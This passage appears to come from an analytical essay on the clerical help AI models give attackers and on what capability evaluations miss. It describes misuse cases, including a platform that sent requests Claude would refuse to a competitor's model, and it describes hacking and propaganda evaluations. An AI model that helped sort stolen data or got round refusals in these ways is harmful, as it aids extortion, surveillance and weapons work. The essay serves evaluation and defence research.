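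Suppose a grant application would take 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work, without the model, and the grant would employ three people for three years. The application would be less than 1% of the project's labour. But the project cannot start without money, and a scientist who can write an application in an hour can apply to more funders. If each application has an independent 20% chance of success, submitting five raises the chance of at least one grant from 20% to 67%. The application may therefore matter far more than the hours it takes, if there are enough suitable funders and somebody checks what the model wrote.

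Another researcher, who was redesigning toxins for a national programme, used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and asked it to keep descriptions of the toxins vague. Any competent writer could have done this ordinary reporting. The researcher needed someone who could be trusted with the details, and Claude was a poor choice because Anthropic found out about the work.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Among those that could also serve harmful purposes, Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

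### Would a clerk or an older model do?

A frontier model cannot provide much uplift by doing work that an older model, a spreadsheet or a clerk on Conti's wages could do nearly as well. The biological cases partly support this objection. One platform served dozens of life scientists, including virologists at military institutions, and automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the operator, but the operator returned within days. If customers got roughly what they needed from the other model, Claude's refusals did little to hinder them.

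The objection is much stronger against a particular model than against AI in general. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what it adds to the models attackers already have, which may be very little for clerical work. A government worried about the total amount of harm also needs to know what AI adds to human labour, which could be much more. Four replies to the objection, based on cost, speed, secrecy and the number of accomplices, mostly concern the comparison with human labour.

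The best-supported advantage of AI is its low cost. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the model cost about 5% of what the participants were paid, or roughly $7.50 per participant, and its users produced 2.7 times as many valid findings. But most of that help was technical, and the model was not one of the strongest. The saving over a low-paid reader in the Enron email tests was smaller. Low cost is a good reason to use AI instead of a clerk, but it also favors cheap models over expensive ones.

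The evidence on speed is mixed. Writing a grant application in an hour is extremely fast, but in the trial by Hong and colleagues, quicker requests for materials did not lead to more correct requests. Speed also matters only if someone is waiting for the result.

Human staff can leak an operation's secrets, as Conti's leaked manuals showed. Using Claude instead of a clerk avoids that risk, but the company that runs Claude might read the conversation. An attacker who cares most about secrecy would do better to run a weaker model on a private machine, as several Chinese teams did. Secrecy is therefore a reason to use AI instead of people, but it weakens the case that frontier models matter.

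Needing fewer accomplices may be the most important advantage, because recruiting, paying and supervising people creates much of the clerical work. The only evidence for this advantage comes from cases, such as Klein's estimate that Claude did the work of a team of about ten in the GTG-1002 campaign, and the Chinese surveillance unit that shrank to a single office. The trials could not measure it because their participants worked alone. Hong and colleagues also blocked email and messaging, so the internet group could not ask anyone for help.

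A frontier model might still give attackers an advantage by doing the whole sequence of steps, even if its clerical work is ordinary. Handing one step of an agent's work to a clerk would interrupt the sequence, and an older model might do the sorting well enough but fail at the steps before and after it. No uplift trial has tested whether frontier models have this advantage.

A trial could test most of these replies safely. Researchers could give people a month to sort and track a large archive of harmless documents, using either a frontier model, an older model, or ordinary software plus a part-time clerk. They would need to measure time taken, missed documents, false entries, and the full cost of each arrangement, including supervision. The trial would show whether the frontier model does clerical work better than the alternatives, but not whether criminals would trust it.

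A developer's definition of dangerous help can exclude clerical work before any trial starts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Clerical skills are not scarce, so clerical help alone could not meet the new threshold, however much it sped up a weapons programme.

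An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, says that Anthropic's assessment of that model also considered whether it could meaningfully accelerate expert researchers. Clerical help is more likely to count under this criterion, because an expert who spends less time on grant applications has more time for experiments. The reviewers urge Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants, which could measure the time saved if the tasks included paperwork.

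## What capability evaluations leave out

Claim C is that capability evaluations miss the clerical help that models give attackers. An evaluation can miss this help because none of its tasks call for it, or because the help does not affect the score. A developer may also measure a clerical skill accurately but not count it as a risk.

### Fifty hacking challenges

In their Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez and colleagues surveyed security experts and also tested a model. They wanted to cover the whole attack chain because they thought existing tests paid too much attention to exploiting flaws. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental Google model, 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, which the player wins by finding a hidden piece of text. The model had 30 turns per challenge and could run one command per turn.

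It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The paper also gives success rates for four groups of skills. If each challenge belongs to only one group, there is only one way to divide the 50 among the groups that matches both those rates and the total of 11. The last column shows that division.

| Skill group | Success rate | Implied result |
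|---|---|---|
| Operational security, such as avoiding discovery | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash is long out of date, so these scores are only of historical interest. The choice of tasks is still informative because it shows how a test meant to be comprehensive can leave out clerical work.

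The 50 challenges did include some triage. The reconnaissance group lists "artifact prioritization", which presumably means deciding which findings on a network deserve attention. That skill shares nine challenges with two others, so perhaps three of the 50 tested it.

The paper's tests omit triage at the end of an attack, when an intruder has a large amount of stolen data to sort. Its list of real attempts to misuse AI includes finding sensitive documents in large data stores, which it places under "actions on objectives." But the techniques it lists for testing that phase are all ways of moving data out of the network, so a model could do well on them without judging whether a file was worth taking.

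Rodriguez and colleagues say that evaluations overlook important work in evasion, obfuscation and persistence (keeping access to a machine), which are mostly technical skills. They also call reconnaissance under-researched, which is closer to claim C because reconnaissance includes some clerical work. They do not argue that evaluators neglect record-keeping or administration.

The paper argues that the main danger of AI in hacking is a collapse in the cost of attacks. The researchers propose re-estimating the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks for each new model, much as economists track inflation. They suggest measuring how long a model takes compared with a person and how easily it can repeat a task against many targets, and either measure would detect clerical help.

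They published success rates and a shaded chart of potential savings. They concluded that current models mainly give attackers speed and scale, but the challenges measured neither. The model solved 11 of 50 challenges, which is good evidence that it could not do the hard tasks but little evidence of how many hours it would save on the easy ones.

### Scoring the hardest step

Suppose that in one challenge, a person would spend eight hours mapping a network and noting what is on it, then two hours writing the exploit. A model that does the first eight hours of work but fails to write the exploit scores zero, the same as a model that does nothing. But an attacker who can write the exploit would save eight hours by using the first model.

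Newer tests often give partial credit, but mostly for progress within exploitation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July, describes five cyber evaluations. Four score how far a model gets in finding flaws or turning them into exploits. Only CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with many dependent stages.

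One of the exploit tests does require triage. It gives the model 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser, and the model must decide which crashes are worth developing into an exploit. However, the score depends only on how far the exploit gets, so the model gets no credit for choosing well if the exploit then fails.

Evaluators have good reason to concentrate on the hardest step, since models end up with similar scores on easy tests. Anthropic dropped an older test called CyberGym because the best models were scoring at or near the maximum. But in clerical work, improvements near the maximum can be valuable. A model that sorts 10,000 files with 95% accuracy makes 500 mistakes, and one with 99.5% accuracy makes 50. On a test of 100 files, the second model would score only four or five points higher.

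The Opus 5 card reports results from both office and hacking tests, so readers can compare how well each kind distinguishes between three Claude models. OfficeQA consists of questions about figures in historical US Treasury documents, and Toolathlon consists of office, data and web tasks across 32 applications.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
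| Firefox, at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |
| OfficeQA | 77.6% | 78.1% | 79.0% |
| Toolathlon | 79.9% | 80.6% | 79.3% |

Mythos 5 produced full exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8, but the three models score within two points of each other on both office tests. None scores close to 100%, so a ceiling on scores doesn't fully explain the similarity. If the models really are equally good at this work, an attacker who switches to the strongest one gains little extra clerical help, and evaluators are right to focus on other capabilities.

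Tests of longer workflows suggest that the models do differ. AutomationBench puts an agent in a simulated company and passes it only if every record ends up correct. Opus 5 completed 26.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 17.0%. On a set of legal assignments, Opus 5 met 93.7% of the marking criteria on average but met all of them in only 23.6% of assignments. Unlike a law firm, which may need every detail to be right, a blackmailer looking for one embarrassing document can tolerate many mistakes, so an older model may already be good enough.

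### Requests that look harmless

A model that checks a million stolen files saves an attacker more than a year of work, even though checking any one of them provides almost no help. So an evaluator who writes tests by asking which requests would be dangerous has little reason to write one about sorting files.

Refusal tests have a similar problem. Anthropic gives its coding agent 61 malicious requests, which it should refuse, and 61 requests that it should help with, such as analysing the output of penetration tests. Opus 5 helped with 99.82% of the second set, which counts as success. But an intruder who wanted help sorting through scan results could send much the same request, and GTG-1002's operators posed as a security firm. Helping is probably still the right policy, since defenders need this analysis constantly.

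Longer conversations provide more clues about a user's intent. In one set of election tests, a simulated user gradually asked for more, and Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of conversations. Anthropic also describes the model declining to write a group of invented people's reactions to a political debate, because they could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. Evaluators therefore know that harmless-looking pieces can add up to something harmful. But these tests measure whether a model will help and don't require an estimate of how much labour the help would save. They also can't cover an operation that splits its work between several companies' models.

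### Work with no entry in the catalogue

Evaluators who take their tasks from a catalogue such as MITRE ATT&CK can easily leave out whatever it does not list. Guru and colleagues point out, for example, that ATT&CK has no IDs for an AI agent that runs a whole attack, decides in real time where to go next, or acts without human involvement. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could cover this behaviour.

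This gap overlaps with the clerical one but is different. An entry for orchestration would probably cover passing results from one stage of an attack to the next, which is partly record-keeping. It would not cover translating for a supervisor, pricing supplies or working out what a scam centre's workers owe.

ATT&CK includes some clerical work, but it is scattered across the catalogue. Acquiring servers and accounts, which is logistics, is included. Guru and colleagues mention automated account management as an example of malware development, and MITRE divides GTG-1002's record-keeping among several entries in its description of the group. Counting observations by entry therefore won't give a total for clerical work.

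The study of banned accounts left out accounts whose activity the researchers could not match to the catalogue. The catalogue may therefore be incomplete, even though all 13,873 observations in the study fitted it.

MITRE has good reason to leave most office work out of ATT&CK. Defenders use the framework to recognise what attackers do, and a gang's payroll leaves no trace on a victim's network. Evaluators need a longer list of tasks because they have to ask what would help the gang.

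### Thresholds based on expertise

Clerical help alone cannot meet CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes this threshold as "functionally replacing rare expert talent".

The lower threshold, CB-1, is broader. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic defines it as significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Obtaining a weapon can involve finding suppliers and placing orders, so help with logistics could count if it were significant. But Anthropic already treats Opus 5 and several earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, so new evidence of clerical help would not change their classification.

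On hacking, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company saw "no indication" that the model "can develop novel offensive capabilities". A model could halve the time every familiar attack takes and still fit that description. Anthropic's threat investigators would count that speedup, because they judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an actual operation.

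Anthropic already uses a threshold based on speed for a different risk. To assess whether Opus 5.5 could accelerate AI research, it looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development that it could attribute to AI. Acceleration from better notes and faster paperwork would count as much as acceleration from better ideas. An equivalent threshold for extortion might be a doubling in the number of victims that a group of a given size could handle. This would be much harder to apply, because Anthropic can't observe a criminal gang the way it can observe its own researchers.

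Biological evaluations have started to include estimates of labour saved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card on an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to complete a research task with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without it. However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which means that much of the labour saved was on plans that probably would not work.

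The 15 days cover everything the model did, including literature review and computational analysis, and the passage gives no separate figure for clerical work. It is also unclear whether "without" the model means without any AI or with an older one. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but wants Anthropic to clarify what result would have crossed the threshold. The same question applies to time saved, since a developer can record that a model saves 15 days without having decided how many days would be too many.

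### Whether clerical help belongs in these tests

Developers can fairly reply that a pre-release test has a narrower purpose. Their time is limited, and they first need to know whether a new model could enable a catastrophe that earlier models could not. Clerical help rarely makes that difference, since attackers can often get it from an older model or a low-paid clerk. The reply is convincing for a single destructive attack, which involves little paperwork.

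The case for testing only capability is weaker for extortion, fraud and surveillance, because the harm depends on how many people the operation reaches. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two risks that help explain why. Capability uplift lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, while throughput uplift makes attacks faster and more numerous. A model can greatly increase throughput without passing any new test of skill, so a developer concerned about both risks needs to test for both.

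### Long simulated attacks

Evaluators may also be testing clerical skill without calling it that. A cyber range is a simulated network with planted weaknesses, which an attacker must cross to reach a set goal, such as taking data or disrupting equipment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, according to the findings Anthropic reproduces.

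Opus 5 completed the first range, a company network called "The Last Ones", in eight of ten attempts. No model had completed "Doing Life", a similar network with basic security measures. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 there, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system, it captured at most three of five flags.

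An agent that loses a password it found at step 5 can't use it at step 15, so a high score is indirect evidence of adequate record-keeping. Irregular built CyScenarioBench partly to expose failures that appear only in long operations, including agents losing track of earlier context. Gemini had much less opportunity to lose track in DeepMind's challenges, which limited it to 30 commands each. Even so, it often got stuck on minor variations of a failed approach, which could reflect poor use of its own history as well as poor strategy.

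These scores still can't show how much record-keeping contributes. An agent that stops at step 14 may have lost a password or been unable to write an exploit, and the step count is the same either way. An agent with a large budget can also make up for poor notes by repeating the reconnaissance. In the handover experiments with programming agents, records reduced effort much more than they improved success. If hacking is similar, the number of tokens used per completed range would be a better measure of an agent's record-keeping than its completion rate.

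Poor notes also hinder an agent less in the ranges than they would in a real attack, because the ranges have no active defenders. The software records detections, but nobody acts on them, so an agent can scan the same machine five times without anyone shutting it out.

The ranges leave out much of the clerical work in a real operation. The institute points out that the agent receives a starting point and an objective, so it does not have to choose a target. The agent attacks one small network at a time, and when the goal is to take data, the test ends once the data has left. A group with thirty targets has to track all of them and then read what it stole, and it may also need infrastructure. Anthropic found that the Russian espionage actor GTG-20006 had AI workflows for researching and registering web domains and for setting up the servers that sent its phishing emails.

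Anthropic's test of covert propaganda covers more of this logistical work. In the test, a model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. The version used for Opus 5 requires the model to find phone numbers and email addresses for new accounts, replace banned accounts, track its results and sometimes adapt to a new order from its operator. With its refusals reduced, Opus 5 scored 23.5 out of 32 on a voter suppression campaign and 26 on one meant to inflame social divisions. Opus 4.8 scored 21 and 24.

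This is a serious attempt to include the administrative side of an operation, but each score combines account management with writing and strategy, so it does not show which of them improved. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction and remained well below the level needed to run an operation autonomously. But most of the propaganda operations that Anthropic and OpenAI have disrupted had plenty of human direction and used models to save staff time, which an assessment of autonomy does not measure.

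### Office-work benchmarks

Developers test clerical skill because businesses pay for it. *GDPval* (2026) presents a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, with tasks based on the work of people with an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI's list of occupations includes purchasing agents, rental clerks and administrative services managers. When the first results came out in 2025, the technology site Gizmodo reported that models did particularly well on the work of rental clerks and of shipping and inventory clerks. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional on 47.6% of all tasks.

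Anthropic reports that Opus 5 led two tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis: a later version of GDPval, and AA-Briefcase, in which models work through projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files. These projects are closer to an attacker's backlog of clerical work than anything in the cyber section of Anthropic's report.

These benchmarks refute the strongest version of claim C, that developers do not know whether their models can do clerical work. A weaker version still holds, because Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much these skills would help an extortionist with twenty victims. The Opus 5 card lists the office results under professional tasks and does not use them in describing the model's cyber capabilities.

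Estimating how much a model's clerical work helps attackers would require more than existing office benchmark results. GDPval's graders compare the quality of finished documents, so a model's win rate doesn't measure how much time it saves. Office benchmarks also assume that users can check facts with colleagues and customers, but a thief sorting stolen mail often can't ask anyone what a file means.

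### Anthropic's targeting tests

A direct test of harmful triage now exists. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published on 10 September 2026, introduced several evaluations of work that intelligence analysts do. In one, the model reads invented social media posts from protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. It has to work out which accounts belong to the same person, then sort people into targets, their close associates, and bystanders. The evaluation has 200 tasks at three levels of difficulty.

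The typical task contains about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about two and a half hours just to read them and much longer to analyse them. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole assessment in about 11 minutes on average, nearly 14 times as fast as a person could read the material. The company says that much of what protects people from this kind of targeting is the cost of analysts' time, so it is treating saved labour as a danger in itself.

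Anthropic also compared its models with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the best models on easy and medium tasks, but did worse on hard ones, where the people in the data were more careful. It sorted people into categories about as well as Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but not as well as Mythos Preview. An agency with easy targets would therefore gain little from using Claude instead, while one pursuing cautious dissidents might gain more.

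Other tests in the set depend more on knowledge than on patience. Mythos Preview located outdoor photographs with a median error of 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for top players of a geography game on a similar task. Few clerks could match that accuracy, so the result is better evidence of scarce expertise than of clerical help. The models differed much less when they had to find people's homes from a week of their posts, with median errors ranging from about 20 kilometres for the best model to 31 for the weakest.

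Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly and that the invented posts can sound artificial. Another limitation is that the score gives equal weight to the share of correct links that a model finds and the share of its claimed links that are correct. A fraudster who wastes time on every wrong target cares more about false links, whereas an agency that loses nothing by watching the wrong person may care only about missed ones. The same score could therefore represent very different amounts of help to each of them.

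The Opus 5 card had no comparable test in July. Anthropic says the new evaluations complement the cases of surveillance and weapons work in its September misuse report, which suggests that evidence of misuse influenced what it tested. The new evaluations make Claim C less accurate for triage, but it remains largely correct for staffing, payments and keeping track of many victims at once.

### How to measure clerical uplift

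A developer could start by measuring the hours of labour a model saves on each clerical function. Sixty people might spend two weeks managing the files of thirty fictional clients, with half of the people using a model, while software logs the time each person spends on records, triage, logistics and reports. At 80 hours each and $30 an hour, wages would come to $144,000, excluding supervisors and markers. The result would be more informative than a grader's estimate of days saved, but it would not show whether the clerical work had been limiting the operation. If a gang can send ransom demands only as fast as its leader approves them, halving the clerks' hours doesn't produce more victims.

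Comparing new models with older ones would be much cheaper. Opus 5 cost $0.89 per task on AutomationBench at a medium setting, so 1,000 tasks would cost less than $900. Running the same tasks on last year's models and on models that anyone can download would show how much a new release adds to what attackers already have, but not how any of these models compares with a clerk. A difference of a few percentage points is also hard to interpret, because it might save a few minutes of correction or let an agent work overnight without a person.

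Researchers could also give an agent a harmless project, such as checking the safety certificates of thirty imaginary suppliers, and remove one function at a time. The agent would do the whole job, then repeat it without shared records, then without triage, and so on. Reliably detecting a fall in success from 60% to 40% would take about 100 runs of each version, or 500 for the full system and four reduced ones. If each run cost $50, the total would be $25,000. The handover experiments already did something similar for records.

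Adding up the effects measured in such an experiment would overstate the total if a project needs all four functions, because removing any one of them stops the project and each then appears responsible for the entire result. Replacing a function with a spreadsheet or a simple script would give a better estimate of uplift than removing it, since a real operation would find a substitute. The experiment would also miss risks that exist only in crime, such as alerting a victim.

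None of these tests would show what attackers ask for. To find out, AI companies would need to label their misuse records by purpose, as clerical, technical or mixed. Labeling a sample the size of Anthropic's 832 accounts would take 832 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person, if two people each spent half an hour on every account. The sample would have to include accounts with too little technical detail to match to ATT&CK, and the company should publish how often the two readers disagreed.

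Labelled records would show how common clerical requests are among the users a company catches, but not how much the model helped those users. The records would omit attackers who run models on their own machines and attackers whose requests looked too ordinary to attract attention. A company could look for the second group by reading a random sample of accounts it has not banned, but its staff would then be reading the private conversations of mostly innocent customers.
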